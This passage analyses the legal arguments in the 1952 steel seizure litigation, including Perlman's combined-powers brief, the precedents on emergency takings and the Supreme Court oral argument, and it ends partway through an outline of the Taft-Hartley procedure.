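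Both sides cited *Larson v. Domestic & Foreign Commerce Corp.* (1949), a dispute over the sale of surplus coal. The Court held that a plaintiff may seek an order against an official who exceeds his statutory powers or whose powers are unconstitutional. This helped the companies because no statute authorized Sawyer to seize the mills. The government relied on a footnote in which the Court said that an owner who can sue for compensation cannot call a taking unconstitutional under the Fifth Amendment. But the footnote applies only when the owner's constitutional complaint is that the government has not paid, not when the official had no power to take the property.

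The government's argument was circular. It offered compensation as a reason for a judge not to decide whether the President had the power to seize the mills, but the judge could not be sure compensation was available until he had decided that question. The companies could sue for compensation, and had no right to an injunction, if the seizure was lawful. If it was unlawful, they had a right to their mills, and the Court of Claims might turn them away because nobody with authority had taken their property.

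### What the seizure would cost U.S. Steel

Even a certain right to sue would not have been an adequate remedy if money could not repair the damage. The best evidence of damage came from Stephens of U.S. Steel, who estimated the cost of almost everything the Wage Stabilization Board had recommended. He expected the terms to cost his company $100.4 million in 1952 and about $141 million in 1953. Higher wage rates accounted for most of this, $79.7 million in 1952 and $101.4 million in 1953. The Board also recommended extra pay for Sunday work from January 1953, which would cost another $14.9 million a year.

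These were large sums, but their precision helped the government, because if Stephens could calculate the cost of each recommendation, the Court of Claims could too. The government's lawyers also thought he had exaggerated. Sawyer had not said he would impose all the Board's terms. Some increase was almost certain anyway, because the companies had raised their own offer to 12.5 cents an hour, a package Stephens himself valued at more than 20 cents with benefits. Kiendl replied that the offer depended on settling every other issue, including management rights.

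The lawyers then turned to profits. Ellis Arnall, the Director of Price Stabilization, had told a Senate committee on 16 April that his office decided whether an industry needed higher prices by comparing its current return with 85 per cent of its return in the best three years from 1946 to 1949. For steel, the minimum was $936 million a year before tax. The industry had earned $1,918 million in 1951, so by Arnall's standard it could absorb about $982 million in higher costs before it qualified for a price increase.

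Arnall's figure was for the whole industry and Stephens's was only for U.S. Steel, so Stephens's has to be scaled up to compare them. U.S. Steel had just over 200,000 employees, and about 650,000 steelworkers walked out on 29 April. If the other companies' costs rose in proportion, the Board's terms would have cost the industry roughly $325 million in 1952 and $460 million in 1953. Adding Stephens's forecast for the cost of supplies would double these figures to about $650 million and $920 million. Both totals are below $982 million. The calculation is rough, and some companies may have been weaker than the industry average, but it suggests that the large producers could have paid the increase without a crisis.

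The argument that the companies could afford the Board's terms was a good answer to the claim that those terms would ruin the industry, but not to the claim that Sawyer had no right to impose them, because a company that can afford a loss has still suffered one. The government's lawyers described the companies as claiming a right to profits above the level allowed by price controls. But Arnall's standard determined when the government had to let prices rise, and did not authorise anyone to spend a company's earnings until they fell to the minimum.

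The companies' more serious injury was the loss of their bargaining position. Stephens swore that he had never offered to settle one issue except as part of a complete agreement. If Sawyer granted the wage increase, U.S. Steel could no longer trade it for concessions on other matters. It could not take the increase back either, since it had not made a general wage cut in fifteen years. The government's lawyers replied that every seizure of this kind puts the government in the employer's place in bargaining, and that owners in earlier cases had received only money. They thought the union shop caused the companies no legally recognised injury.

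The lawyers also undermined the remedy they were offering, which was for the companies to sue for their losses in the Court of Claims. They told the Supreme Court that the seizure had saved the companies from a costly strike and that this benefit had to count against any damages. They also quoted with approval the reasoning of four justices in the Pewee Coal case, who had thought that the mine owner should recover nothing for a wage increase the government had ordered, because he had not shown that he could have run the mine without it. The lawyers were preparing to argue in the Court of Claims that the steel companies had no losses to recover.

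### The harm to the public

The government weighed the companies' losses against affidavits from the officials responsible for defence. Secretary of Defense Lovett swore that weapons and military equipment took 13.5 per cent of the country's carbon steel, 32.4 per cent of its stainless steel and 84 per cent of the special alloys used where ordinary steel would fail. Ammunition took 35 per cent of one form of steel, and 80 per cent of that ammunition went to Korea. He added that the government had already extended the rearmament programme by about a year, to 1955, for economic reasons, and that a halt in steel production would increase a risk he thought was already as high as it should be.

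The Atomic Energy Commission was building new plants for nuclear weapons production at Savannah River in South Carolina, Paducah in Kentucky and Fernald in Ohio. The projects needed unusual kinds of steel, and their stocks were abnormally low. Gordon Dean, the Commission's chairman, said that any interruption in deliveries was likely to delay the plants, and that the delay would eventually keep the country from producing weapons at the rate the President had ordered.

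Stocks of steel might not have met the country's defence needs even for a short time, although direct military and atomic uses took only about 15 per cent of the iron and steel shipped in February 1952. Henry Fowler, who ran the National Production Authority, explained that a factory that lacked one alloy or one type of bearing might have to stop work even if it had everything else. He estimated that a one-week stoppage in steel could delay the production of engines and turbines by as much as a month.

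Some of the other evidence was weaker. Sawyer calculated that a ten-day stoppage would mean the loss of 1,500 miles of highway and 96,000 feet of bridge. These losses were real but hard to see as a military emergency. Soon after the seizure, the government also lifted its controls on deliveries of steel for consumer goods and export, which it would hardly have done if it expected another stoppage soon.

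The companies did not contradict the affidavits and accepted that the country needed steel, but they disputed whether an injunction would stop production. Bromley told Pine that the President could use the Taft-Hartley Act as soon as the companies had their mills back. Lovett and Dean could say what would happen if the mills closed, but they had no special knowledge of whether a court order could keep the steelworkers on the job.

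On the evidence before Pine, the government had the stronger argument about which side faced the greater harm. A long strike might have cost lives, while the companies stood to lose money and bargaining strength. Pine took a serious risk when he doubted that a strike would follow. The government's case was much weaker against an order that would have left Sawyer in charge of the mills.

### The request to freeze wages

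The wage freeze Kiendl requested was an order of that kind. It would lead to the harm that Lovett and Dean described only if the union struck against it. Kiendl argued that the union could not lawfully do so, because the Supreme Court had held in the 1947 coal case that workers in seized mines were government employees for this purpose.

Baldridge was not reassured. He said there had already been three unofficial strikes since the seizure, and that if a judge cast doubt on its legality, the union might feel free to call a national one. He also thought the order would be unfair, because the steelworkers had lost their power to strike and U.S. Steel wanted them to lose their wage increase too, while it kept its right to sue for damages. In the Supreme Court, the government's lawyers suggested that all the companies secretly wanted this "enviable situation" but that the other companies had been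 too embarrassed to ask for it.

The other companies had asked for a wage freeze. Bromley told Pine that Bethlehem would accept one if it could not have its mills back, and on 1 May every company in the case asked the Court of Appeals for one. In their Supreme Court brief, the companies asked the Court to at least keep the freeze in place if it would not uphold Pine's full injunction.

The Supreme Court's order of 3 May tested Baldridge's fears, because it did almost exactly what Kiendl had proposed. Baldridge was right that a freeze would weaken the pressure on the companies to settle, but the union did not strike against it. After the White House talks failed, the union said it would try to keep production going, and the mills ran until the Court ruled on 2 June. The workers knew a decision would come soon, so a freeze of several months might have ended differently. Still, the events of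 May suggest that Pine could have protected the companies from a wage increase without stopping steel production.

The government also seems to have made a mistake in April. If Baldridge had agreed to leave wages alone for a few weeks, U.S. Steel would have had no urgent injury, and the other companies would have had a much weaker complaint. The argument that money was remedy enough would then have been at its strongest. But the government refused, both in Pine's court and in the Court of Appeals, to give up its power over wages, and that power made the companies' injury immediate.

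### How the Supreme Court disposed of the argument

On 2 June the Supreme Court rejected the argument in a few sentences. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the claims that the companies had an adequate remedy and would suffer no irreparable injury were closely related, if not identical. Both depended largely on the government's assurance that the companies could recover full compensation even if the seizure was unlawful.

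Black gave two reasons for not relying on the government's assurance. Earlier decisions, including *Hooe*, had cast doubt on whether the Court of Claims could pay for property that officials had taken unlawfully, and the assurance did not remove that doubt. Seizing a going business was also bound to cause losses that would be difficult or impossible to measure. He therefore agreed with Pine that there was no reason to put off the constitutional question.

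Black did not weigh the affidavits of Lovett and Dean against the companies' losses. Justice Felix Frankfurter came closer to doing so in a separate opinion, where he called balancing the equities "lawyers' jargon for choosing between conflicting public interests". He thought Congress had already made that choice when it declined to include a power of seizure in the Taft-Hartley Act, and that a judge could not use his discretion over injunctions to make a different one.

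Frankfurter also saw that the government's argument, if it succeeded, would keep courts from reviewing almost any claim of extraordinary presidential power. A president who claims such a power will nearly always say that some great public interest requires it, and under the government's argument, danger to that interest would be enough to stop a court from asking whether the power exists.

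## May: the Supreme Court brief and the claim from combined powers

The argument about remedies could save the seizure only if the justices declined to decide the constitutional question. In case they did decide it, Solicitor General Perlman needed a better account of the President's power than the one Baldridge had given Judge Pine. He set it out over sixty pages in Point II of the *Brief for Petitioner*, which also carries Baldridge's name. Perlman argued that Truman had used several constitutional powers at once, for a limited time, to meet a single emergency, and that together these powers authorized the seizure.

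The steel companies filed their *Brief for Plaintiff Companies* (1952) on 10 May. It answered the argument the government had made to Pine and in Perlman's petition, which already contained parts of the new case.

### The question Perlman put to the Court

Perlman began with the principle of judicial restraint that a court should not lay down a constitutional rule broader than the facts of the case require. He then described the facts so that they seemed to require only a narrow rule. Truman had taken the mills temporarily in a grave emergency. The government would pay just compensation, and Truman had told Congress twice that he would abide by whatever it enacted. A justice could uphold this seizure without deciding what a president might do in another crisis.

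Perlman then turned to the source of the power, writing that Truman had brought "the sum of his powers" to the emergency: the executive power, the command of the armed forces, the conduct of foreign affairs and the duty to execute the laws. The steel dispute involved all of them, because troops in Korea needed weapons, the United States had promised equipment to its allies, and Congress had enacted a large rearmament programme that depended on steel.

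Perlman then reduced the constitutional question to "one of means". He argued that nobody could have doubted the seizure's validity if Congress had authorised it. The federal government therefore had the power to take the mills, in his view, and the Court had only to decide whether the President could choose seizure to deal with the crisis. Perlman quoted *Hirabayashi v. United States* (1943), which upheld a wartime curfew on Japanese Americans, to show that the President had "wide scope" in choosing his means.

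This step assumed most of what Perlman had to prove. The companies did not dispute that Congress could authorise seizures, and they listed seven statutes in which it had done so, but they denied that the President could order one alone. *Hirabayashi* was also poor support, because the sentence Perlman quoted gave the "wide scope" to the executive and Congress together, and he applied it to the President alone. The companies pointed out that Congress had passed a statute to back the curfew in that case.

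### What had changed since April

| | Baldridge before Pine | Perlman's brief |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the power | Article II as a whole, with "inherent, implied or residual powers"; no statute | Four constitutional powers taken together, with the defence statutes and treaties as laws to execute |
| Limits | Elections, impeachment and the duty to pay compensation | A temporary seizure, a grave emergency, compensation and the Bill of Rights |
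| Courts | No review of whether there was an emergency | Review assumed for the sake of argument |
| Congress | No power to reduce the President's inherent power | The President will accept any law that Congress passes |

Perlman had disowned the word "unlimited" in his petition, and in Point II he did not repeat Baldridge's argument that a court could not restrain Sawyer because he was the President's "alter ego". He rarely used the word "inherent" there except when reporting what legislators and earlier Attorneys General had said.

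The largest change concerned Congress's power to limit the President. According to the *Brief for Plaintiff Companies*, the government's memorandum to Pine had claimed that Congress could not limit the President's inherent power. Perlman now relied on Truman's readiness to obey any new law, but did not say that the Constitution required him to obey it. He concluded, however, that Truman's authority was valid "in the absence of such revision" by Congress, which implies that a statute ending the seizure would also have ended the power.

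Perlman conceded less about the courts. He cited a test from *Hirabayashi*, under which judges ask whether there was "any substantial basis" for the government's action, and was confident that Truman would pass it. But he only assumed, without conceding, that the justices could apply the test to a president's finding of an emergency. In a footnote he quoted *Chicago & Southern Air Lines v. Waterman* (1948), in which the Court had said that judges should not overturn executive decisions based on secret intelligence they have not seen. Whether courts could review the finding made little difference in 1952, because the companies accepted that a long steel stoppage would be disastrous. But a president whose facts were in dispute could use the same footnote to return to Baldridge's position.

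Perlman could use the Bill of Rights to answer some of the questions that had embarrassed the government in April, because it would prohibit a president from seizing a newspaper or executing a government lawyer. Pine's question about taking Baldridge's house was harder. Under Perlman's theory, a president could take a house in a grave enough emergency if he paid for it. The owner could keep it only by persuading a judge that the emergency was not real, and Perlman had not agreed that a judge could decide that.

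He had also kept the broadest part of Baldridge's theory, arguing that the Vesting Clause was "a grant of all the executive powers of which the Government is capable". His authorities included the passage in Theodore Roosevelt's autobiography that sets out the stewardship theory. If the Vesting Clause grants that much, the limits in the brief describe only what Truman had done in this case, not the extent of his power.

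The companies said that the government had repudiated an "appalling claim" but that its "basic argument remains unchanged". They were right about the Vesting Clause but less fair about the rest, because the government was now claiming a power that Congress could override, which is much smaller than one it could not.

Their main historical comparison had the same weakness. In 1637 the lawyers of Charles I argued that the King, as commander in chief, could make the English counties supply ships for defence without Parliament's consent. John Hampden refused to contribute, and a majority of the twelve judges decided for the King. Some of them held that he alone could judge the danger and that no statute could bind him. Parliament later annulled the judgment and impeached several of the judges. Those judges' view of the King's power was very close to what Baldridge had argued, but much less like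 the Supreme Court brief, in which the President promised to obey Congress.

### Whether several powers can make one

Perlman argued first that each of the four Article II powers was broad enough by itself to support the seizure, and then that the Court need not choose among them. The combination therefore mattered only to a judge who had rejected the first argument, since if one clause, such as the Vesting Clause, covered the seizure, the President needed no other. For that judge, Perlman had to explain how the clauses could together authorize a seizure that none of them authorized alone.

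Perlman argued that presidents had always drawn on more than one clause. When the first Congress debated in 1789 whether the President could dismiss officials, its members relied on both the Vesting Clause and the Take Care Clause. Chief Justice Taft used the same two clauses in *Myers v. United States* to uphold the dismissal of a postmaster. In *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936), the Supreme Court relied on several provisions to describe the President as the nation's representative abroad, though no clause calls him that. Perlman also cited Washington's proclamation of neutrality in 1793 and more than 100 occasions on which presidents had sent forces abroad without a declaration of war or the approval of Congress. He compared the demand for a single clause to the old rules of pleading, under which a person with a good claim could lose by putting it in the wrong form.

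*Myers* is a sound example of combining clauses. A president who must see that the laws are executed, and who must work through subordinates, needs to be able to remove those who will not execute them. Both clauses support that conclusion, and a reader unconvinced by one has more reason to accept the conclusion after reading the other. But both clauses in *Myers* concerned control over executive officials. The companies quoted Taft's own description of the power as "general administrative control of those executing the laws". Benjamin Fairless of U.S. Steel became an executive official only through the seizure itself, when Sawyer made him one.

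*Curtiss-Wright* gave Perlman less support. Congress had passed a resolution allowing the President to ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war. The government prosecuted an American company for conspiring to sell machine guns to Bolivia, and the company argued that Congress had given the President too much discretion. The Court upheld the resolution. It did not need its sweeping remarks about the President's own authority in foreign affairs to reach that result, because he had acted with Congress's approval. The case also concerned exports to a foreign war, while the steel seizure arose from a domestic wage dispute. The companies did not mention the case in their brief.

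They attacked the combined-powers argument in general terms. In their view, the government was claiming that an action no single clause or statute authorised "somehow achieves validity" when lawyers read them all together. They called this putting a label on the lack of authority.

Separate constitutional powers can sometimes jointly justify a government action. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the Supreme Court upheld a national bank, although the Constitution does not mention banks. Chief Justice John Marshall pointed to the powers to tax, borrow money, regulate commerce and wage war, and reasoned that a government with all these tasks may create an institution that helps it perform them. Perlman quoted *McCulloch* on adapting the Constitution to "the various crises of human affairs", but he could equally well have cited it to support his argument from combined powers.

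Marshall, however, was writing about Congress. The Necessary and Proper Clause, which ends Article I's list of congressional powers, lets Congress make the laws needed to carry out its own powers and "all other Powers" of the federal government, including the President's. Article II has no such clause. The companies therefore argued that any leftover federal power would belong to Congress. This was their best answer to Perlman. The Constitution does allow useful means that no single clause names, but it expressly authorises Congress to provide them.

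Adding the powers together also did not establish that Truman could take a mill from its owner. His command of the army, his promises to allies and the rearmament laws gave him reasons to want steel, and his executive power gave him Sawyer to carry out an order. The combination could help only if at least one of the powers already extended to private property at home, and the most likely candidate was the Commander-in-Chief Clause. Perlman's case therefore depended more on the decisions about military takings than on his theory of combined powers.

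### What the courts had decided about taking property

In *Mitchell v. Harmony* (1852), the Supreme Court had considered a military officer's power to take property. During the war with Mexico, a trader named Harmony brought a wagon train to El Paso. An American force of about 1,000 men was preparing to march 300 miles to Chihuahua, and its commander wanted the traders' wagons for protection and their 300 drivers as extra men. Lieutenant Colonel Mitchell ordered Harmony to accompany the force. The Mexicans captured the wagons. Harmony sued Mitchell, and the jury awarded Harmony $90,000 without leaving its seats.

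The Supreme Court upheld the verdict. It said that an officer may take private property when the danger is "immediate and impending" and the civil authorities would act too late, but the jury had found no such emergency. Perlman emphasised the Court's recognition of the power, while the companies pointed out that the officer had lost. Perlman added that upholding the verdict was the only way to get Harmony paid, since no court could yet hear a claim against the United States and Congress had promised to cover the judgment. That may explain some of the sympathy for Harmony, but the rule still requires whoever takes the property to prove the emergency. Baldridge had denied this requirement, and Perlman would not fully concede it.

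Perlman thought that *United States v. Russell*, which the Court of Appeals had relied on for its stay, would by itself support Truman. Army quartermasters had taken three Mississippi steamers during the Civil War, used them and returned them. The owner sued for payment and won. Perlman wrote that the Court "squarely held" that the government may take property in an emergency, but the parties were disputing whether an 1864 statute barred the owner's suit. The statute prevented the Court of Claims from hearing claims for property that the army had appropriated.

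*Russell* still helped Perlman because the Court had spoken of ships needed to supply "an army in a distant field" and had accepted the quartermasters' own statements as proof of military necessity. But the Court required a danger so urgent that it left no time for delay or for "any other source of supply". The companies argued that a steel strike did not meet this test. The threat had been plain since before the union's contracts expired in December, and the larger problem of finding steel for defence was two years old.

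Perlman answered by dividing emergency takings into two kinds. In the first, an army destroys property to keep it from the enemy, as Union troops did when they burned railway bridges in Missouri, and the owner may get nothing. In the second, the government takes property for its own use and pays for it. An owner who is paid is no worse off than one whose land the government condemns in the ordinary way, so Perlman thought a less extreme emergency should be enough to justify the second kind.

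The best illustration was *Alexander v. United States* (1904), a Court of Claims case about a Pennsylvania farm that the War Department had occupied as a training camp after the fighting with Spain had ended, apparently without a statute. The court noted that the land was more than 1,000 miles from the nearest enemy, but it treated the occupation as proper and ordered compensation. *Alexander* undercut the companies' claim that a commander in chief may take property only within a theatre of war. But the case was a dispute about payment, and the army had put soldiers on the land without taking over the farmer's business or setting wages.

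The companies had a case of their own, *Brown v. United States* (1814), that Perlman's brief does not discuss. During a declared war with Britain, the Supreme Court held that the government could not confiscate British property on American soil, in this case timber in Massachusetts, until Congress authorised it. Confiscation is harsher than temporary use with payment, so the case does not settle the matter. But if a declared war alone did not let the executive confiscate enemy property, it is hard to see why the fighting in Korea allowed it to take over American-owned steel mills.

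The *Prize Cases* were no more relevant, because Lincoln's navy had captured ships and cargoes under the law of war at sea. The companies added that Lincoln had an old statute allowing him to use force against an insurrection, and that Congress had later ratified the blockade. Neither *In re Neagle* nor *In re Debs* concerned the taking of property. In *Neagle*, the Court decided that California could not try the marshal for the killing. In *Debs*, where President Cleveland had left the railways with their owners, it upheld the jail sentences of union leaders who had defied an injunction.

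Two other cases, including *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.*, did involve the seizure of mines during labour disputes. In *Pewee*, the government had argued that it had not "taken" the mine but had merely looked after it as a receiver would. The Supreme Court disagreed and awarded compensation. Perlman now used this defeat to argue that if there had been a taking, the President must have had the power to take. The companies gave the same answer as Pine and quoted the government's own *Pewee* brief in support: "Neither party has challenged the validity of these particular actions".

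The other was *Dakota Coal Co. v. Fraser* (1919), Judge Amidon's decision about the Governor of North Dakota, which Perlman called "substantially identical" to the steel case. Miners went on strike on 1 November 1919. The western half of the state burned lignite, a soft coal that crumbles in the open air, so people could not store it for the winter. Within days a heavy snowstorm hit and the temperature fell to between eight and ten degrees below zero Fahrenheit. The owners refused to reopen the mines, and the Governor sent in the militia. Amidon observed that "rhetoric is a poor substitute for coal" and refused the owners' request for an injunction.

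This was the only case on Perlman's list in which owners asked for their property back during a strike and a judge turned them down on the merits of the emergency. It was a weaker precedent for the steel seizure because it concerned a state governor rather than a president. An appeals court had also vacated the decision because the dispute was over, which left it with little authority.

### Seizures by earlier presidents

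Perlman said the historical practice would be enough even without the court decisions. His main examples were the seizures by Lincoln, Wilson and Franklin Roosevelt that Baldridge had described to Pine. Lincoln had acted when the capital was in danger of being cut off, and Wilson after Smith & Wesson defied his labour board. But Roosevelt's first seizure came six months before Pearl Harbor, so Perlman could show that the practice was not limited to declared wars.

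The more useful part of his history was its detail on the debates in Congress, which Baldridge had only mentioned. In 1862 the sponsors of a bill to let Lincoln take over railways and telegraphs said it gave him no power he did not already have. In 1943 Senator Tydings proposed ratifying Roosevelt's seizure of the coal mines. The Senate rejected the idea after Senators Connally and Barkley warned that ratification might cast doubt on the President's constitutional power.

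This is better evidence than the seizures, because it comes from the branch whose power the President was supposedly taking. But a legislator may be glad to support a president during a war without believing that he can act without a law. Connally also told the Senate that no statute explicitly authorised the seizure of plants in labour disputes, and that Congress should "confirm and ratify, if necessary" what Roosevelt had done, so he was evidently not certain whether Roosevelt had needed Congress's approval. On both occasions Congress then passed a temporary law.

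Perlman's footnotes include some facts that were awkward for his case. One concerns General Swartwout, who took ships for an operation on the St Lawrence in 1813. The owner sued him in a New York court and won $2,500, which a committee of Congress thought the government should repay. Another explains that Attorney General Knox advised Theodore Roosevelt against taking over the Pennsylvania coal mines in 1902 largely because he considered the strike a local matter. Perlman could fairly reply that a national steel strike in 1952 was not local.

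Truman's own actions two years earlier were harder to explain. During the coal strike of 1950 he used the Taft-Hartley Act, and on 3 March he asked Congress for authority to seize the mines. The steel companies argued that he would not have asked if he already had the power. A president may prefer a clear statute to a disputed constitutional claim, so the request does not prove that Truman thought he lacked authority. But the government was relying on what presidents had done in the past, and this was the most recent example.

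### Jackson's statement and the laws Truman had to execute

The precedent most likely to worry a member of the Court came from Justice Robert Jackson, who had been Attorney General in June 1941. On 9 June Roosevelt seized the North American Aviation plant at Inglewood, California, where a strike had stopped production. Jackson defended the seizure in a public statement, saying that the President had a duty, "constitutionally and inherently rested upon" him, to keep the country's defence effort "a going concern".

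Jackson based this duty on several sources. Congress had passed laws directing the President to equip a larger army, strengthen the navy and supply the Allies under the Lend-Lease Act. To carry them out, the President could draw on "the aggregate of all such laws" and had a wide choice of methods. As Commander in Chief, he also had to make sure that the armed forces were not "paralyzed" for lack of supplies that Congress had paid for. Attorney General Francis Biddle wrote in similar terms about Montgomery Ward in 1944, although he could also cite the War Labor Disputes Act. Perlman's combined-powers argument of May 1952 therefore took over a theory that Jackson had used when he had no seizure statute to cite.

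Perlman described the situation in 1941 as "substantially identical". One important difference was that North American built aircraft for the military, whereas the steel mills supplied the whole economy. The companies complained that Sawyer had seized their plants without regard to how much of each plant's output went to defence. Jackson had also been speaking as an advocate when he publicly defended his President as Attorney General, and he was free to think differently as a judge.

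Jackson's reasoning led to the last part of Point II, in which Perlman argued that the Take Care Clause alone could justify the seizure. Baldridge had given Pine a few sentences on the weapons promised to NATO allies, which Perlman developed into a full argument. The laws a president must execute include treaties as well as statutes, as the Court had said in *Neagle*. The United States had agreed in the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 to treat an attack on one member as an attack on all. It was arming its allies under the Mutual Security Act of 1951, at a cost of about $13 billion over two years. Congress had appropriated more than $130 billion for defence and foreign aid since the Korean War began, and it had passed the Defense Production Act to ensure that the military got the materials it needed.

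Perlman concluded that the President had to keep the mills open, because Congress had ordered a rearmament programme that could not continue without steel. He acknowledged that no statute specifically prescribed a seizure. But Pine had accepted that a president could use troops to protect the mail, and Perlman saw "no less clear an implication" of power in the defence laws.

This was the most promising argument in the brief, because it tied the President's power to decisions Congress had made and would not have let him seize a business to serve a policy of his own. Its weakness was that the laws were only loosely connected to the seizure. When Cleveland sent troops to clear the railway lines, they removed an obstruction to a service that federal law required. No law required the steel companies to accept the Wage Stabilization Board's terms or the union to keep working. If a president may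 do whatever helps achieve a law's general purpose, a large enough defence programme would let him take over almost any industry, since nearly all contribute to it.

The treaty left open which branch of the American government had to act, because its members promised to carry out its provisions "in accordance with their respective constitutional processes".

The defence statutes also contained their own methods for obtaining property, including requisition and condemnation. Perlman cited these sections to show that Congress did not object to drastic interference with private owners, but they are better evidence that Congress wanted to decide how the government interfered. The companies relied on *Little v. Barreme* (1804), which arose from an undeclared naval war with France. Congress had authorised the navy to stop American ships sailing to French ports. President John Adams ordered his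 captains to stop ships coming from French ports as well, which would have made the law much harder to evade. The Supreme Court made Captain Little pay damages for obeying the order. Chief Justice Marshall suggested that the President might have had the power to seize the ships if Congress had not already specified how to do it.

On that reading, the Take Care argument depended on whether existing law had left Truman any room to act. Perlman left the Taft-Hartley Act to Point III, where he argued that it did not prevent a seizure. In Point II he relied on Congress's inaction since 8 April, writing that in more than a month it had "done nothing to repudiate or countermand" Truman's action.

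That was true only of Congress as a whole. Earlier in the same brief, the government's lawyers noted that the Senate had amended three spending bills to forbid the use of their funds for any seizure that Congress had not authorised. A wider ban had failed in April, but the three amended bills were waiting for the two houses to settle their differences.

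## 12 and 13 May: the oral argument and the statutes Truman had not used

The Supreme Court heard the case on Monday 12 and Tuesday 13 May. John W. Davis, a former Solicitor General and the Democratic candidate for president in 1924, spoke for the steel companies. Perlman had two and a half hours to argue for the government. The justices used much of that time to ask why Truman had chosen his own method instead of one Congress had given him.

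### Davis's history of the seizure laws

The government had conceded that no statute specifically authorised the seizure. Davis went through the seizure laws anyway, because he thought they showed how Congress viewed the power. In the transcript published with Korman's primer, he begins with section 120 of the National Defense Act of 1916. It let the President place compulsory orders for military goods in wartime, or when war was imminent, and seize a factory whose owner refused to fill them. Congress suspended that section in 1947. Section 9 of the Selective Training and Service Act of 1940 gave a similar power and also expired in 1947.

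Davis thought Congress had first allowed seizures in labour disputes in the War Labor Disputes Act of 1943, which it passed over Roosevelt's veto. The Act set a 60-day limit for returning plants and barred new seizures after the war ended. The government had to keep a seized plant's existing terms of employment unless the War Labor Board approved a change. Truman's order let Sawyer set new terms himself, which gave him more freedom over wages than Congress had allowed during the Second World War.

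The 1943 Act expired in June 1947. In 1952, two laws allowed the government to take property, the Selective Service Act of 1948 and the Defense Production Act of 1950, but neither provided for seizing a plant to stop a strike. Davis concluded that Congress understood the power to seize property, believed that only Congress could grant it, and had granted it "sparingly".

The laws show that Congress granted seizure power sparingly. They are weaker evidence that Congress thought the President had no such power without them, since Perlman could quote legislators from 1862 and 1943 who said he had it. Frankfurter would give weight to such remarks only if they came from a committee chairman or the sponsor of a bill. When Perlman replied that Senator Connally had been a chairman, Frankfurter answered, "Senators are very versatile." Davis's argument was stronger, because a Congress that believed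 the President could seize plants anyway would have had little reason to set expiry dates and restrict wage changes.

Davis also cited a law that Congress passed in April 1952, after the seizure. It extended many of the President's emergency powers but said that nothing in the extension authorised the seizure "of any privately owned plants or facilities which are not public utilities". Davis exaggerated when he called this a clear denial of the power to seize, because Congress had said only that those particular laws did not authorise seizures, and Truman had not relied on those laws. But the provision made it harder for Perlman to argue that Congress was content with what Truman had done.

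Davis then listed the President's powers under Article II and argued that Congress or the Senate could check nearly all of them. The power to pardon was the one clear exception. On the Take Care Clause, he said that a president could not proclaim a law himself and then execute it.

Frankfurter asked Davis about *United States v. Midwest Oil Co.*, the case on President Taft's withdrawal of public oil land, which Davis had argued for the government. Davis said the Court had not gone as far as he had asked, and that Taft had taken nobody's property. He recalled that Justice Day, who dissented, had sent a note reproaching him, "a Jeffersonian Democrat", for winning the case.

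Davis read Baldridge's exchange with Judge Pine aloud to the justices. He acknowledged that the government had since made a "rather studied effort to retreat", but he called the new language a "mere gloss upon words". He argued that the government still claimed that the President alone judged the emergency and chose the remedy.

### The questions Perlman could not settle

Perlman complained that Davis had ignored the war in Korea and the need for steel, and stressed that Truman had twice invited Congress to act. Jackson asked how Congress could overrule the President if the Constitution gave him independent authority: "Don't you refute your own argument?" Perlman said the question did not arise, because Truman had promised to obey Congress. When Vinson asked directly whether Congress had the power to stop the seizure, Perlman replied, "No, sir, I do not concede the power." Later he told Douglas,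 "There is no question about the power of Congress." The government's claim looked moderate only if Congress had that power, because otherwise nothing but Truman's promise bound him to obey.

Black asked several times whether he had to consider only the Constitution or also a statute. Perlman said at one point that the government relied on at least two statutes, then that the power came from the Constitution, and finally that the statutes helped to show that the companies could sue for compensation. When Douglas asked for one law that justified the seizure, Perlman named the Defense Production Act, arguing that the government could not equip the armed forces unless the mills kept running. Douglas pointed out that the same reasoning would apply to everything the budget allowed the President to buy, including farm produce.

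The questioning also weakened the government's precedents somewhat. Perlman cited Wilson's 1918 seizure of Smith & Wesson as one made without statutory authority. Frankfurter reminded him that Wilson had a statute, section 120 of the 1916 Act. Perlman replied that Wilson had not followed its procedure, but admitted that a lieutenant colonel had testified that he thought the seizure rested on that section. He agreed with Frankfurter that the evidence was "cloudy".

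Jackson himself distinguished the 1941 seizure of North American Aviation from the steel case. He said that the company had been under direct contract with the government, which owned the materials in the plant, and that its owners had welcomed the seizure. His statement as Attorney General had gone on to compare the situation to an insurrection, a passage Perlman had not read out. The steel dispute was an ordinary disagreement over wages and conditions. "I claimed everything, of course, like every other Attorney General does," Jackson said.

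These differences were real, but they did not fully answer Perlman, who was relying not only on the facts of 1941 but also on Jackson's principle that a president must find means to carry out the defence laws. Jackson replied with two examples of Roosevelt's restraint. Roosevelt had waited for an act of Congress before touching foreign ships stranded in American ports, and he had withheld some torpedo boats from Britain because Congress had forbidden the transfer. Perlman answered that Congress had not expressly forbidden the steel seizure.

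On the second day Perlman said that the country was at war. Jackson agreed that "it looks like war to me", but he said Congress had specifically disclaimed it as a war, and asked whether the Court could call it one when the President did not. Frankfurter added that Perlman had told Douglas the day before that he was not relying on the War Powers Act. Perlman then relied on the text of Truman's order, which invoked his position as Commander in Chief. This reply was fair but limited. A president commands the army whether or not Congress has declared war, but several of Perlman's precedents came from declared wars or the Civil War, and he could make full use of them only if Korea counted as a war.

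Douglas and Jackson pressed Perlman hardest on the limits of the President's power to seize property. Douglas asked if steel was in the same category as wheat, clothing and flour. Perlman said that none of these needed the same uninterrupted production. Jackson could not see why another commodity would be less open to seizure if the President decided that the country required it. Perlman replied that "the end of it is always in this Court."

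This went beyond the brief and was the opposite of what Baldridge had told Pine. The justices doubted that they could or should enforce the limit Perlman described. Jackson said that deciding what was an emergency was not their business. Clark pointed out that the government had referred in its own brief to secrets it could not reveal, and asked how judges could then get the facts.

### The Taft-Hartley Act

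The Taft-Hartley Act set out a procedure for strikes that threatened national health or safety:

1. The President may appoint a board of inquiry, which reports the facts and each side's position but makes no recommendations.
2. After the report, he may direct the Attorney General to ask a federal court to forbid the strike.
3. If the court agrees, the two sides must keep trying to settle. After 60 days the board reports again, including the employer's last offer.
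4. The workers vote on that offer in a secret ballot within 15 days, and officials certify the result within another five. These periods make up the 80 days.
5. The injunction then ends. The President reports to Congress and may recommend further action, and the union may strike.

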